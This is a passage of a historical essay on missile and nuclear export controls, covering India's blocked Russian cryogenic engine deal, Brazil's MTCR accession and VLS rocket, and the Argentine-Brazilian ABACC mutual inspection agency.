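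The NPT's discrimination between states did much less to bring about India's 1998 tests. The treaty's 1995 extension and the test-ban treaty did add pressure, and Rao's preparations for a test came within months of the extension. But the test-ban treaty formally treats all parties equally, since it forbids every one of them to test. In practice it favoured states that had already finished testing and gave the others a reason to hurry. France and China both held a last series of tests in 1995 and 1996 before they signed, although the NPT recognised them as nuclear-weapon states and they could not complain of nuclear apartheid.

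## Missile controls and the space rockets of India and Brazil

In 1967 India and Brazil argued together for a right to peaceful nuclear explosives, and by about 1990 they were in a similar dispute over rockets. India wanted an engine that could lift communications satellites, Brazil wanted parts for a small satellite launcher, and the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) did not want to sell them. India and Brazil had a better case than in 1967, because countries were already using satellites to forecast monsoons and carry telephone calls.

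### Why suppliers treat a launcher as a missile

A satellite launcher and a long-range ballistic missile both need large rocket motors, stages that separate in flight, and accurate guidance. *Missile Technology Sale Draws U.S. Sanctions* (Scherr, 1992) quotes Richard Boucher, a US State Department spokesman, as saying in May 1992 that there was "no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes", so governments had to draw it based on the technology. The MTCR does this with its range and payload threshold for Category I, and nearly any rocket that can put a useful satellite into orbit exceeds it.

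The regime's promise not to impede national space programmes is therefore of little use to a country that still has to buy its launcher technology. The regime's controls hindered the seven founding states much less. Japan, one of the seven, had already built its 1970s launchers under licence from an American company.

Some of the best evidence for the suppliers' view came from India, which first tested the Agni, a medium-range missile, in May 1989. Indian engineers had taken the missile's first stage from SLV-3, the country's first satellite launcher. Brazilian companies had also turned research rockets into missiles.

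American intelligence analysts were less sure than Boucher that space launchers and missiles were interchangeable. In a 1995 estimate quoted by Bowen (1997), they expected a country that bought a launcher and converted it into an intercontinental missile to face obstacles "roughly as challenging" as those in building such a missile from the start. Congress's auditors later questioned the estimate's assumptions. Even if the analysts were right, they were writing about intercontinental missiles, and India and Brazil could both have reached their neighbours with missiles of much shorter range.

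India's dispute was over a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, both kept extremely cold. Such engines are poorly suited to weapons because, according to The Wire Science, an army needs its missiles at short notice, while fuelling a cryogenic engine and preparing the rocket takes days. The first American and Soviet intercontinental missiles used liquid oxygen, though not liquid hydrogen, and both countries soon replaced them with missiles that could be kept ready to fire. India already had solid-fuel motors for missiles of that kind.

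Boucher answered that the regime's rules forbade the sale regardless of how India meant to use the engines. This position has some merit, because if members had to judge how useful each item would be in a weapon, every buyer would argue that its order was harmless, and every seller with a contract at stake would agree. But a rule that ignores purpose will sometimes block harmless sales. The Indian engine sale was probably one of them, at least if one leaves aside what India's engineers might have learned from making the engine.

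### The Glavkosmos contract

The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) needed a cryogenic engine for its Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV), a rocket meant to carry satellites of about 2.5 tonnes towards the orbit 36,000 km up where a satellite stays above the same point on Earth. ISRO had tested a small cryogenic engine of its own in 1989 and drawn up a project for a full-sized stage. The government told parliament in the Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Rocket Engines from Russia* (1993) that ISRO had decided to buy instead to avoid the risks of development and have the GSLV within five years.

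In January 1991 ISRO signed a 2.35 billion rupee contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet space agency's trading arm. Glavkosmos was to deliver two finished stages by 1995 and teach Indian industry to make the rest.

ISRO made its cryogenic engine deal with the Soviet Union at a very bad time. The United States had just made sanctions mandatory by law for trade of this kind, according to *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR*, a 2026 opinion article in The Week. Within a year, the Soviet Union had broken up. The article puts the engine's total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) at about fifty times the MTCR's limit. The contract also included production technology, on which the Guidelines are strictest.

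S. Chandrashekhar, who worked in ISRO's launch vehicle office, later told the science journalist Gopal Raj that the deal "clearly violated the provisions of MTCR" and that he had expected Moscow to give in to American pressure. He said, "But no one in ISRO was willing to listen to me."

The United States imposed sanctions on both organisations on 11 May 1992. For two years neither could buy American goods that needed an export licence, sell anything to the United States or win US government contracts. In *U.S. Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992), the State Department offered to consider a waiver if they cancelled the deal.

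Members of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, spent an hour the next morning condemning the decision. The Lok Sabha's *Re. U.S. Sanctions Against ISRO and Glavkosmos* (1992) records no dissent. Saifuddin Choudhury said that the MTCR's members had imposed it on "the Third World countries only", to stop them developing space technology for farming and weather forecasting. Jaswant Singh, who would attack "nuclear apartheid" six years later, said that India had never accepted the MTCR and that the United States could not impose it. He also asked where the MTCR had been when Washington sold Harpoon missiles to Pakistan.

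Singh's last point was weak, since the Harpoon is an anti-ship missile well below the Category I threshold. Choudhury was more accurate, although the sanctions had also hit Russia. The rule was formally neutral, but it most burdened states that had not yet built a launcher, most of which were poor.

Unlike Singh, Margaret Alva, the minister who replied for the government, insisted that the contract did not violate the MTCR. Five days earlier, in the Rajya Sabha's *Suspension of Rocket Technology Transfer by Russia* (1992), she had confirmed to the upper house that India had accepted every obligation the transfer required. So India was arguing both that the rules did not bind it and that it had obeyed them. These positions are compatible, but the second was probably wrong, as Chandrashekhar had seen.

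India's public case also depended on keeping the engine separate from missiles, which some of its defenders made harder. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire*, S.K. Singh, a former head of the foreign ministry, asked who the Americans were to say "they will have missiles and nobody else will". His complaint about unequal status is fair, but it also suggests a desire for missiles, which is close to what the State Department suspected.

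The sanctions did little damage, and in February 1993 the Indian government called their effect on the space programme minimal. American pressure on Russia mattered far more. According to The Week, Russia could sell commercial launches and join the International Space Station if it dropped the contract, and both were worth much more than India's order. On 16 July 1993 Russia told the Indian ambassador in Moscow that Glavkosmos could no longer transfer the technology. It invoked force majeure, the clause that excuses a party when events outside its control make performance impossible.

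Yashwant Sinha, an opposition member, called this "a matter of national humiliation" in the Rajya Sabha's *Re. Indo-Russian Cryogenic Rocket Contract* (1993). ISRO's chairman, U.R. Rao, said that July, "We are not interested in mere engine selling", according to a press report kept by Sikh Heritage Education (1993).

In March 1994 Russia agreed to sell India four engines, with an option on three more, but no technology. India took all seven and, according to Business Standard, paid the 2.35 billion rupees set in the original contract. The compromise complied with the MTCR's ban on selling the means of production.

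### Was the United States protecting its launch industry?

Many Indians thought that Washington was worried about competition and had used missiles as an excuse. Jaswant Singh suggested as much in questions to the Lok Sabha, asking whether ISRO had not first negotiated with the Americans for the same engine and found the price too high, and whether the Americans had not then objected when it turned to France. Choudhury added that the American company General Dynamics and the European launch company Arianespace had both bid for the work in 1989.

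Margaret Tutwiler, the State Department's chief spokeswoman, admitted that an American firm had held talks on selling India a rocket engine but said the firm had dropped the idea of its own accord, according to a report in Sikh Heritage Education's newspaper archive. Indian officials disagreed about how far the talks had gone. According to another report in the archive, Rao maintained that ISRO still held a contract signed by General Dynamics, which Alva had denied.

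These talks show that an American company wanted the business, but not that the US government would have allowed the sale, for which the company would have needed an export licence. Singh also spoke only of buying the engine, while the Russian contract included the know-how to make it, which was the part Washington was most determined to stop.

American trade policy is better evidence. In September 1993 the United States and Russia signed an agreement that capped the number of commercial satellites Russia could launch to high orbit and limited how far it could undercut Western prices. The same month the White House announced that it would not encourage new launcher programmes abroad, citing both proliferation and doubts about their economic viability. So the United States was openly managing competition in the launch market while it pressed Russia over India.

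Still, India was a distant competitor. According to India Environment Portal's *Countdown to self reliance*, India hoped to enter the launch market by 2000, and one ISRO scientist valued a single foreign order at $100 million. The security motive is enough to explain the sanctions, because American law left officials little choice once they had decided that the sale fell under the MTCR. What the United States offered Russia is clearer evidence of the commercial motive. Indian politicians had reason to suspect that the missile argument was a pretext, but they had no proof.

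### How much time India lost

ISRO had hoped to fly the GSLV by 1996, but it first flew in April 2001, about five years late, with a Russian engine. The dispute accounts for some of the delay, since India had no firm agreement on engines between July 1993 and March 1994. Late Russian deliveries account for more of it. The government told the Lok Sabha (1995) that it expected the first stage by the end of 1996, but by May 1997 Business Standard was reporting that Glavkosmos might not deliver it even by that December.

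India's own engine took much longer. The government approved 3.35 billion rupees for it, about 40 percent more than the whole Russian contract, and planned a test by the end of 1998 (*India Boasts Capability*, The Moscow Times). The first Indian cryogenic stage flew on 15 April 2010. A fuel pump stopped, the engine shut down within a second or two of igniting, and the rocket fell into the Bay of Bengal. ISRO redesigned the pump and tried again on 5 January 2014, this time putting a 2.1-ton communications satellite into orbit (Clark 2014, *GSLV soars to space with Indian cryogenic engine*).

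That was fifteen years behind the government's plan, but the MTCR was not to blame for all of the delay. The government made the plan after Russia had withdrawn the technology, so most of the overrun came from ISRO badly underestimating the work. The effect of the refusal is better measured against the date when India would have flown an engine built with Russian help. The GSLV was not ready until 2001 even with finished Russian engines, so an Indian copy would probably not have flown much before 2003. By that measure, the refusal delayed India by about ten years, though this estimate could be off by three or four years in either direction.

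The programme had other setbacks. In 1994 police in Kerala arrested Nambi Narayanan, who was leading the cryogenic project, on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false. The GSLV also failed for reasons unrelated to the Indian engine. The government told the Lok Sabha that a first-stage booster had caused the 2006 failure. In December 2010, eight months after the Indian stage failed, a flight with a Russian stage was lost when a group of electrical pins snapped, according to Davis (2014).

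Some Indian analysts now think the refusal helped India. Goswami argues in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* that countries like India can turn denial into a long-term advantage by building their own capabilities, and expects US controls on semiconductors and AI to push China to do the same. India did end up with its own engine, but the 1991 contract already included a plan to make the engine in India, so the refusal delayed India's self-reliance.

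When ISRO's engineers began designing their own engine, they had seven Russian engines to study and two mock-ups for ground tests. They may also have had Russian drawings. In The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*, an ISRO scientist claimed that colleagues had obtained them before the transfer stopped. The first Indian engine follows the Russian design closely.

India had also become self-reliant once before by acquiring foreign technology. In the 1970s, before the MTCR existed, a French company taught ISRO to make its Viking engine, and India still builds a version of it for both of its main launchers. The best evidence for Goswami's side is a second, larger cryogenic engine, which ISRO designed itself and which helped send a lander to the Moon in 2023. Engineers who had spent twenty years on the first cryogenic engine may well have learned more than they would have by copying drawings.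 But India could wait that long because it had money, a large corps of engineers and Russian engines to fly in the meantime. Few countries subject to export controls have all three.

### What Brazil got for joining

Brazil faced the same rules and eventually joined the group that made them. It had been developing research rockets called Sonda since the 1960s, at first with American help. In 1979 it began a programme to build its own satellites, a launcher called the VLS, and a launch site at Alcântara, near the equator.

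Brazil's space rocket technology was also used for weapons, which gave the suppliers plenty to worry about. Bowen (1996), in *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR*, describes a space programme under a commission chaired by the armed forces' chief of staff. In the 1980s two Brazilian firms started developing ballistic missiles from Sonda technology, and one of them sold Iraq artillery rockets derived from the same technology. Brazilian engineers reportedly helped Iraq extend the range of its Scud missiles. The armed forces also had a secret programme to develop a nuclear weapon.

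The refusal that Brazil felt most came in 1989. Arianespace had offered Brazil the Viking engine and the ability to make it, to improve its bid for a contract to launch two Brazilian satellites. India had acquired the same technology in the 1970s without serious trouble, but this time the United States persuaded France to stop the transfer. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against proliferation, said in its article *The Brazilian Bomb* that the European firms were motivated by "greed". Commercial interest pushed suppliers to sell in this case, whereas India charged that it made them refuse.

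By the early 1990s work on Brazil's VLS rocket had nearly stopped, and the Pentagon identified guidance and control as the programme's worst gap. In February 1994 Brazil moved its space programme to a new civilian agency and promised to follow the MTCR's Guidelines. Its Senate passed an export control law on 5 October 1995, and the MTCR's members admitted Brazil six days later. To join, Brazil had to have given up one family of ballistic missiles, but it could keep the VLS.

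Bowen gives three reasons for the change besides the return of civilian rule: Argentina was no longer a rival, the embargo had stopped the launcher, and Brazil hoped for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Zaborsky (2003), in *The Brazilian Export Control System*, likewise traces Brazil's export controls to President Cardoso's years in office, when the country also joined the NPT. Access to technology was one motive among several, although Brazilian politicians talked about it openly. Senator Hugo Napoleão expected the new export law to help Brazil acquire sensitive technology abroad.

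Argentina had joined the MTCR in 1993 on worse terms than Brazil, which kept its VLS launcher. Under American pressure, President Menem's government had cancelled the Condor II, a medium-range missile developed with Egyptian and Iraqi involvement, and given up the parts for destruction. Argentina had no launcher of its own when it joined.

Membership brought Brazil some relief. In 1995 the United States found that Russia had sent Brazil missile technology, but waived the sanctions required by law to encourage Brazil to join the regime. The United States and Brazil signed an agreement on civilian space cooperation in March 1996, and Brazilian officials expected German help with the VLS. However, the regime does not give members a right to buy anything from one another, and American policy still discouraged new launchers.

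The VLS never reached orbit. On its first flight, in November 1997, one of its motors failed to ignite. The second rocket broke down in flight in December 1999. On 22 August 2003, three days before the planned third launch, a motor caught fire on the pad at Alcântara and the resulting explosion killed 21 technicians and engineers. The official inquiry criticised the programme's safety management and years of inadequate funding. Brazil cancelled the VLS in 2016.

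The evidence that the embargo caused these failures is mixed. Suppliers had mainly withheld guidance equipment, while the three failures began in solid-fuel motors, which Brazil had been making for decades. The embargo may have contributed by slowing the work and keeping out foreign experts who could have spotted weaknesses. Money probably mattered more. India put almost half of its $330 million space budget for 1995–96 into the GSLV, according to FlightGlobal, and Brazil never spent on that scale.

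Brazil had more success finding foreign users for Alcântara, its launch site near the equator, where rockets need less fuel. Most commercial satellites contain American parts, so nearly every customer needed US permission to launch there. In 2000 the two governments signed a technology safeguards agreement that required Brazil to keep its own engineers away from American equipment at the site. Brazil's Congress would not approve it. Critics objected to areas that Brazilians could not enter freely and to a ban on spending launch fees on rockets like the VLS.

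Brazil also tried to launch Ukrainian rockets from Alcântara. In a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later released, the State Department told Ukraine that it did not oppose this, as long as no rocket technology reached Brazil. By then, Brazil had belonged to the MTCR for more than thirteen years. It pulled out of the Ukrainian venture in 2015, before any rocket had been launched.

Brazil's Congress approved a revised safeguards agreement that Brazil and the United States had signed in March 2019. It loosened the limits on launch fees but still bars Brazil from spending the fees on Category I rockets. In December 2025 a South Korean company made the first commercial attempt to reach orbit from Alcântara, and lost its rocket soon after lift-off.

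Joining the MTCR brought Brazil relief from penalties and some customers for its launch site, but Brazil did not get the launcher technology its politicians had most hoped for. Some supporters of the MTCR would call that a success. The essay on missile treaties in *Fighting Proliferation*, which uses Brazil as its example, warns that a global treaty would have to compensate some of its parties, often with the technologies it was meant to restrict.

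### India's entry and the American change of 2025

India began to seek membership of the export control groups, including the MTCR, after its nuclear agreement with the United States (Chaurasiya 2024). Italy blocked its first attempt to join the MTCR in 2015, during a quarrel over two Italian marines whom India had charged with killing fishermen. India joined in June 2016. PRIO's *India's Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime* contrasts this membership with the sanctions of 1992, the best known of many curbs that India had faced under the regime.

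India joined on very different terms from Brazil. Brazil had to end a family of missiles it had never put into service, while India already had a working nuclear missile force and gave up none of it. The members had good reasons to admit India. It could by now export missile technology, so they gained by having it follow the Guidelines, and the United States wanted a partner against China. Still, a government that compared the two cases would conclude that it is better to build the rockets first and join afterwards.

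When India joined the MTCR in 2016, it no longer needed the cryogenic engine it had been refused. The quickest benefit of membership was military. Russia and India had jointly developed the BrahMos cruise missile and kept its range just under the MTCR's 300 km limit, and within months of India's entry they agreed to extend it. The gains for civilian space have been slower. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) welcomed an American move towards case-by-case review of satellite exports, which would benefit India as an MTCR member. It noted that the old presumption of denial had too often meant outright denial.

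President Biden went further on 3 January 2025, with the memorandum that extends case-by-case review to launchers for selected partners. A few days later, American officials briefed the Indian government in New Delhi and said the change would help commercial space cooperation. The memorandum changed only how the United States applies the Guidelines, so other members can still refuse such exports.

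In 1992 Boucher defended the sanctions on India by saying that suppliers had to judge the technology because they could not judge its purpose. Under the new policy, the United States judges the buyer instead. Christopher Ford, who had run nonproliferation policy at the State Department, had proposed something similar in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022). He thought that the MTCR suited the 1990s, when the worry was a few "rogue" states, and that suppliers should now control exports by destination as well as by type of item.

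The new American policy on the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) answers India's old complaint, since a trusted partner can now have a request for civilian rocket technology considered. But it also makes the two tiers more explicit. Henry Sokolski, who heads an American nonproliferation research centre, objected that the White House was sharing dangerous technology with "people like us" and presenting this as nonproliferation. Khan (2025), in *America's new MTCR policy*, quotes him with approval and predicts that the policy will make the regime look biased. Khan writes from Pakistan, which is outside the MTCR and has an obvious interest in the matter, but Sokolski has no such interest and reached much the same view.

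In 2026 the MTCR's Guidelines still contain the presumption of denial, but India is now a member and builds its own cryogenic engines. In July 2025 a GSLV with an Indian cryogenic stage launched NISAR, a radar satellite that ISRO had built with NASA. Pakistan, like India in 1992, is outside the regime and under US sanctions. In December 2024, two weeks before Biden's memorandum, the United States imposed sanctions on the state agency that runs Pakistan's ballistic missile programme, and Pakistan's foreign ministry complained of double standards and discrimination.

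## Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants

Brazil joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1995 on terms that other governments had written, but it had more say over nuclear inspections. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, neither of which had signed the NPT, agreed to open all their nuclear plants to a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. In their letter *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda*, the two countries' UN ambassadors, Tropepi and Danese (2025), write that these reciprocal inspections have "no parallel in the world".

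### Two treaties refused

Argentina and Brazil abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the NPT in 1968. Argentine diplomats complained that the treaty would disarm the disarmed. João Augusto de Araújo Castro, Brazil's ambassador in Washington, argued that it would freeze the world's distribution of power.

But Argentina and Brazil also stayed out of a treaty that treats all its Latin American members alike. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967, bans nuclear weapons throughout Latin America and the Caribbean and requires every member to accept IAEA safeguards. Argentina signed it but did not ratify it. Brazil ratified it in 1968 but was not bound by it because, unlike most members, it refused to waive a set of conditions that had to be met before the treaty took effect.

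So unequal status cannot fully explain why Argentina and Brazil refused the NPT. They objected to both treaties partly because they wanted to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions and to run plants without foreign inspection. Argentina did have some grounds for objecting, because the IAEA wanted to use the safeguards agreement it had drafted for the NPT. Argentina saw this as an indirect way of imposing the treaty it had rejected.

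Both countries then built uranium enrichment plants outside safeguards. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily. Reactor fuel usually needs 3 to 5 percent and a bomb about 90 percent, and the same kind of plant can produce either. Argentina secretly began building its plant in 1978 at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Brazil had bought enrichment technology from West Germany under safeguards in 1975, but it worked badly. The Brazilian navy developed its own centrifuges without telling the IAEA.

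Technology denial was part of the reason. A 1978 American law cut off nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that refused safeguards on all its plants, as both countries did. Oliveira (2014), who worked at ABACC, writes that both countries developed the technology independently because they would otherwise have been left without it. That is probably true of reactor fuel, but it does not explain Brazil's secret weapons programme. Nobody has found evidence that Argentina ever decided to build a bomb.

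### From a river dispute to mutual inspection, 1979–1991

The Argentine and Brazilian armies had long planned for war against each other, but the countries' most serious quarrel of the 1970s was over the water of the Paraná river, where Brazil was building the giant Itaipu dam upstream of Argentina. Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled that dispute in October 1979. On 17 May 1980, the military rulers of Argentina and Brazil signed a nuclear cooperation accord in Buenos Aires. Argentina lent Brazil uranium and sold it metal tubing for fuel rods, and a Brazilian factory made part of an Argentine reactor vessel.

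The accord included no inspections, but it proved useful in November 1983, when Argentina revealed its uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. The outgoing military government told Brazil's president before it told the public, and Brazil reacted calmly. In September 1987 Brazil's president, José Sarney, likewise told Argentina before he announced publicly that Brazil too could enrich uranium.

By then both countries had civilian governments. Raúl Alfonsín, who became Argentina's president in December 1983, proposed mutual inspections in 1985, but Brazil's armed forces opposed them. When he and Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu on 30 November 1985, they settled for a joint declaration of peaceful purposes and a working group of diplomats and nuclear officials. Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Sarney invited Alfonsín to open the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant at Aramar in April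 1988. Sarney visited Argentina's plutonium separation laboratory at Ezeiza that November.

The presidents' visits showed the officials who ran the plants that their own presidents wanted the secrecy to end, and they let technicians from the two countries meet. They were not a form of verification, because a visitor cannot measure how much uranium is in a plant by walking through it.

Brazil reversed its position on inspections under Fernando Collor, its first directly elected president in almost thirty years. In September 1990 he publicly closed a deep shaft that the military had dug for a nuclear test at an air force base in the Amazon. Two months later he and Carlos Menem, Alfonsín's successor, met at Foz do Iguaçu and announced a common system for accounting for nuclear material. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they also decided to begin reciprocal inspections and to open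 talks with the IAEA on a joint safeguards agreement.

The two governments signed the treaty that created ABACC on 18 July 1991 in Guadalajara, Mexico. They promised not to test, make or acquire any nuclear explosive, even for peaceful purposes, as long as there was no technical way to tell peaceful explosives from weapons. In 1967, Brazil had refused to accept a ban on peaceful explosives. The treaty also preserved each country's right to use nuclear fuel in submarines.

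### How the inspections work

Each government appoints two of the four members of the commission that runs ABACC. A secretariat of twelve officers, six from each country, plans the inspections and evaluates the results. The two countries swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year.

According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), its inspectors work in their own countries' nuclear industries, and the secretariat calls them in for particular missions. ABACC considers this an advantage, since they know how such plants run. It could also be a weakness, because an inspector who works at a Brazilian fuel plant has some interest in how strictly Argentina's inspectors will later treat that plant.

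Plant operators record all nuclear material that enters, leaves or changes form, and their national authority sends the accounts to ABACC, which passes them to the IAEA. Inspectors from the other country then visit to check the accounts against the material at the plant. They measure items with portable instruments, take samples for laboratories to analyse, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. Some inspections are unannounced.

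Mutual inspection protects each country against cheating by the other. It would do little to protect anybody else if the two governments cheated together, which is the best argument for also involving the IAEA. The four-party agreement, published as the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), gives the IAEA the right and the duty to see that safeguards cover all nuclear material in both countries. The IAEA must take account of ABACC's work, but it also makes "independent measurements and observations". The two agencies coordinate their visits, take samples from the same items, and share equipment. ABACC must send the IAEA a report on each inspection it makes under the agreement.

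If the secretariat finds an anomaly, the commission must report it to the two governments. Neither country can outvote the other in the commission, so a serious dispute would have to go to the presidents. If one country commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the Guadalajara treaty and notify the UN and the Organization of American States.

Routine differences with the IAEA go to a liaison committee, which meets at least once a year. If negotiation fails to settle a legal dispute, any party can take it to a tribunal of five arbitrators. The IAEA names two arbitrators, and Argentina, Brazil and ABACC jointly name two more. These four choose the chair.

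The tribunal cannot rule on the most important question, whether material has been diverted. If the IAEA's board finds that it cannot verify that nothing is missing, the two countries cannot take that finding to arbitration. The board can also demand urgent action while another dispute is still before the tribunal. NTI notes that the IAEA would refer a case of non-compliance to the UN Security Council. Argentina and Brazil have equal rights in ABACC, but the final decision would rest with a body where each of the five nuclear-weapon states, whose privileges they had objected to, has a veto.

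Argentina and Brazil also wrote fewer of the terms than they implied in speeches. Much of the four-party agreement closely follows the IAEA's standard text for non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT. The main additions are a role for ABACC and a preamble stating that the two countries "voluntarily requested" safeguards and keep their right to nuclear energy "without discrimination". ABACC's role was a real gain, while the preamble mainly helped both governments present the agreement at home.

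### ABACC's size and workload

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 112 | 119 |
| Designated inspectors | 100 | 98 |
| ABACC surveillance cameras | 47 | 45 |
| Nuclear material, in significant quantities | 4,655 | 4,780 |

The 2025 figures come from ABACC's website. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. Most of the two countries' material is natural uranium, low-enriched uranium or spent fuel, which would need a lot more processing before it could be used in a bomb.

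ABACC is small for an agency that monitors about 75 facilities. In 2024 it had twelve officers and eleven support staff, and it called on 55 of its 100 inspectors. The inspectors also made 61 visits to check that plants matched their declared designs. The annual report does not include a budget.

Although Argentina and Brazil follow the same rules, inspections placed a heavier burden on Brazil in 2024. Argentina had twice as many facilities, but inspectors spent 387 working days in Brazil and only 156 in Argentina, and made 15 of the 17 unannounced inspections in Brazil. One reason was a campaign to move spent fuel into dry storage at Brazil's Angra 2 reactor, which kept inspectors there almost continuously from April to September. Brazil has not called this discriminatory, presumably because the same criteria apply to Argentina.

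ABACC found no sign in 2024 that either country had broken its commitments. This finding would be more convincing if its inspectors had caught an attempt to cheat in the past, but no such case is publicly known. ABACC's safeguards also mainly check material that the two countries have declared, and Brazil has refused the wider inspections that the IAEA uses to look for undeclared activities.

### Joining Tlatelolco and the NPT

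The presidents watched their representatives sign the four-party agreement in Vienna on 13 December 1991, but it came into force only on 4 March 1994, after Brazil's Congress spent two years considering it. Meanwhile, Argentina, Brazil and Chile proposed amending the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which allowed its own regional council to order special inspections. The 1992 amendments gave that power to the IAEA alone. The three countries thought this would better protect their industrial secrets. Argentina became a full party to the treaty in January 1994 and Brazil that May. Tropepi and Danese credit ABACC with preparing the way for this.

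Argentina joined the NPT on 10 February 1995, and Brazil followed on 18 September 1998. Neither needed a new inspection system, because the four-party agreement satisfied the safeguards requirements of both treaties. The IAEA confirmed this in letters to Argentina in 1997 (IAEA 1997) and in further letters in 1999 (IAEA 1999).

When Brazil joined the NPT, its Congress approved the treaty on the understanding that the nuclear-weapon states would take effective steps towards eliminating their arsenals. This did not change Brazil's legal duties, but it let Brazilian diplomats keep calling the treaty unequal after Brazil joined.

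### Why they did it

Civilian rule is the usual explanation for this cooperation, but it fits the later steps better than the earlier ones. Military governments settled the river dispute, signed the 1980 accord and gave the first advance notice of an enrichment plant. Sarney was a civilian, yet the navy's programme grew under him and he did not accept inspections. Inspections seem to have depended on a president with enough authority over the armed forces to open their plants, which Brazil did not have until Collor.

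Both countries were also nearly broke. Inflation reached about 3,000 percent in Argentina in 1989 and about the same in Brazil in 1990. Argentina began building its Atucha II reactor in 1981 and could not finish it until 2014. The shortage of money made secret plants harder to justify and foreign credit more valuable, but both countries had kept building those plants through the debt crisis of the early 1980s. It also doesn't explain why they chose mutual inspection instead of closing the plants or signing the NPT.

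At first, American pressure had almost the opposite of its intended effect. The 1978 export ban gave both countries a reason to develop enrichment on their own and a shared grievance to discuss. Suppliers had more influence once they offered something in return for inspection. In 1990 West Germany, which had sold reactors to both countries, announced that it would soon supply only states with safeguards on all their plants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) adopted the same condition in 1992.

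Argentina and Brazil probably wanted both to reassure each other and to satisfy suppliers, since they created ABACC and also made an agreement with the IAEA. ABACC alone would have been enough to reassure each other, and an ordinary IAEA agreement would have satisfied suppliers without the expense of ABACC.

Reciprocity is the feature that Argentina and Brazil themselves praise most. It was not enough on its own, since Brazil had turned down Alfonsín's offer of it in 1985, but it made acceptance easier once Collor wanted an agreement. He could tell his admirals that Argentina's plants were opening on the same terms, and that the inspectors at Aramar would include Argentines, the neighbours from whom the navy had supposedly been protecting Brazil. He would probably have found it harder to persuade them to admit only IAEA inspectors, although South Africa accepted that in 1991, after it had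 dismantled its bombs.

### An alternative to the NPT, or a way into it?

For several years ABACC worked as an alternative to NPT membership. From 1994 to 1998 Brazil had safeguards on all its nuclear material and belonged to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, but remained outside the NPT. The suppliers accepted this, admitting Brazil to the MTCR in 1995 and the NSG in 1996. Brazil therefore helped write the export rules that accompany the NPT for more than two years before it joined the treaty.

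The arrangement answered most of Brazil's practical complaints. Brazil helped run the inspections, faced the same inspection rules as its neighbour and could again buy nuclear goods. But the United States still had no duty to accept inspection, and China could still lawfully keep its bombs. ABACC could not change this because neither country belonged to it.

Once Brazil had accepted inspection and renounced nuclear explosives, staying out of the NPT was only a way to protest. Joining required little more of it, and could help its relations with Washington and its campaign for a permanent seat on the Security Council. So ABACC was also a route into the NPT, at least for Brazil. The case is weaker for Argentina, because Menem was aligning the country with the United States on almost every issue and had taken it out of the Non-Aligned Movement in 1991. He might well have signed the NPT without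 ABACC.

Argentina and Brazil kept their enrichment plants, which many suppliers would have liked them to close, and an inspectorate of their own. But they accepted the duties they had rejected in 1968, and the five nuclear powers conceded nothing, so one could argue that the two countries simply gave in slowly. They settled for changes in how inspection worked, which the IAEA could grant without anyone amending the NPT. India, which held out for a change in its legal status, is still outside the treaty.

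### Why nobody has copied it

Governments praise ABACC, but after 35 years no other pair of rivals has set up anything similar. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials* (2021) without a vote, and Tropepi and Danese quote its description of ABACC as a "reference of best practice". ABACC also promotes regional systems itself. ABACC (2026) reports that one of its officers presented a paper in Texas in August 2026 on what such systems add to international safeguards.

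The two Koreas came closest. On 31 December 1991, eighteen days after the ceremony in Vienna, they agreed on a declaration that banned nuclear weapons, enrichment and reprocessing from the peninsula. Each would inspect sites that it chose and the other agreed to, under a joint commission with equal numbers from each side. The commission met through 1992 but never agreed on how to carry out inspections. South Korea wanted to visit suspect sites at short notice, and North Korea wanted access to American bases in the South. That year, IAEA inspectors also found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

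The Korean declaration was stricter on paper than the Guadalajara treaty, which allows enrichment. But the Koreas had gone straight to inspection after four decades of hostility, while Argentina and Brazil had first spent eleven years trading uranium, giving each other notice and visiting each other's plants. North Korea was also hiding nuclear activity. Mutual inspection can't make a government stop wanting a bomb, but it can reassure two governments once both have lost interest in one.

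In South Asia, Pakistan proposed mutual inspections to India in 1979 and again in the 1980s. India declined because an agreement with Pakistan would have left China's weapons untouched. Under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, the two countries exchange lists of these sites every 1 January, and they did so in 2026, less than eight months after a brief war. The lists give locations, but nobody checks them. Both countries now have nuclear weapons, so they would have to disarm before they could fully copy ABACC, although they could in theory inspect each other's civilian reactors.

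ABACC officials explained their system at a 2011 IAEA forum on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. Israel is the obvious obstacle to adopting it in the region, because the system starts with a complete list of nuclear material and Israel has never admitted having nuclear weapons. The system would suit Iran and Saudi Arabia better, since neither has a bomb. But Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Saudi inspectors could not protect it from either country.

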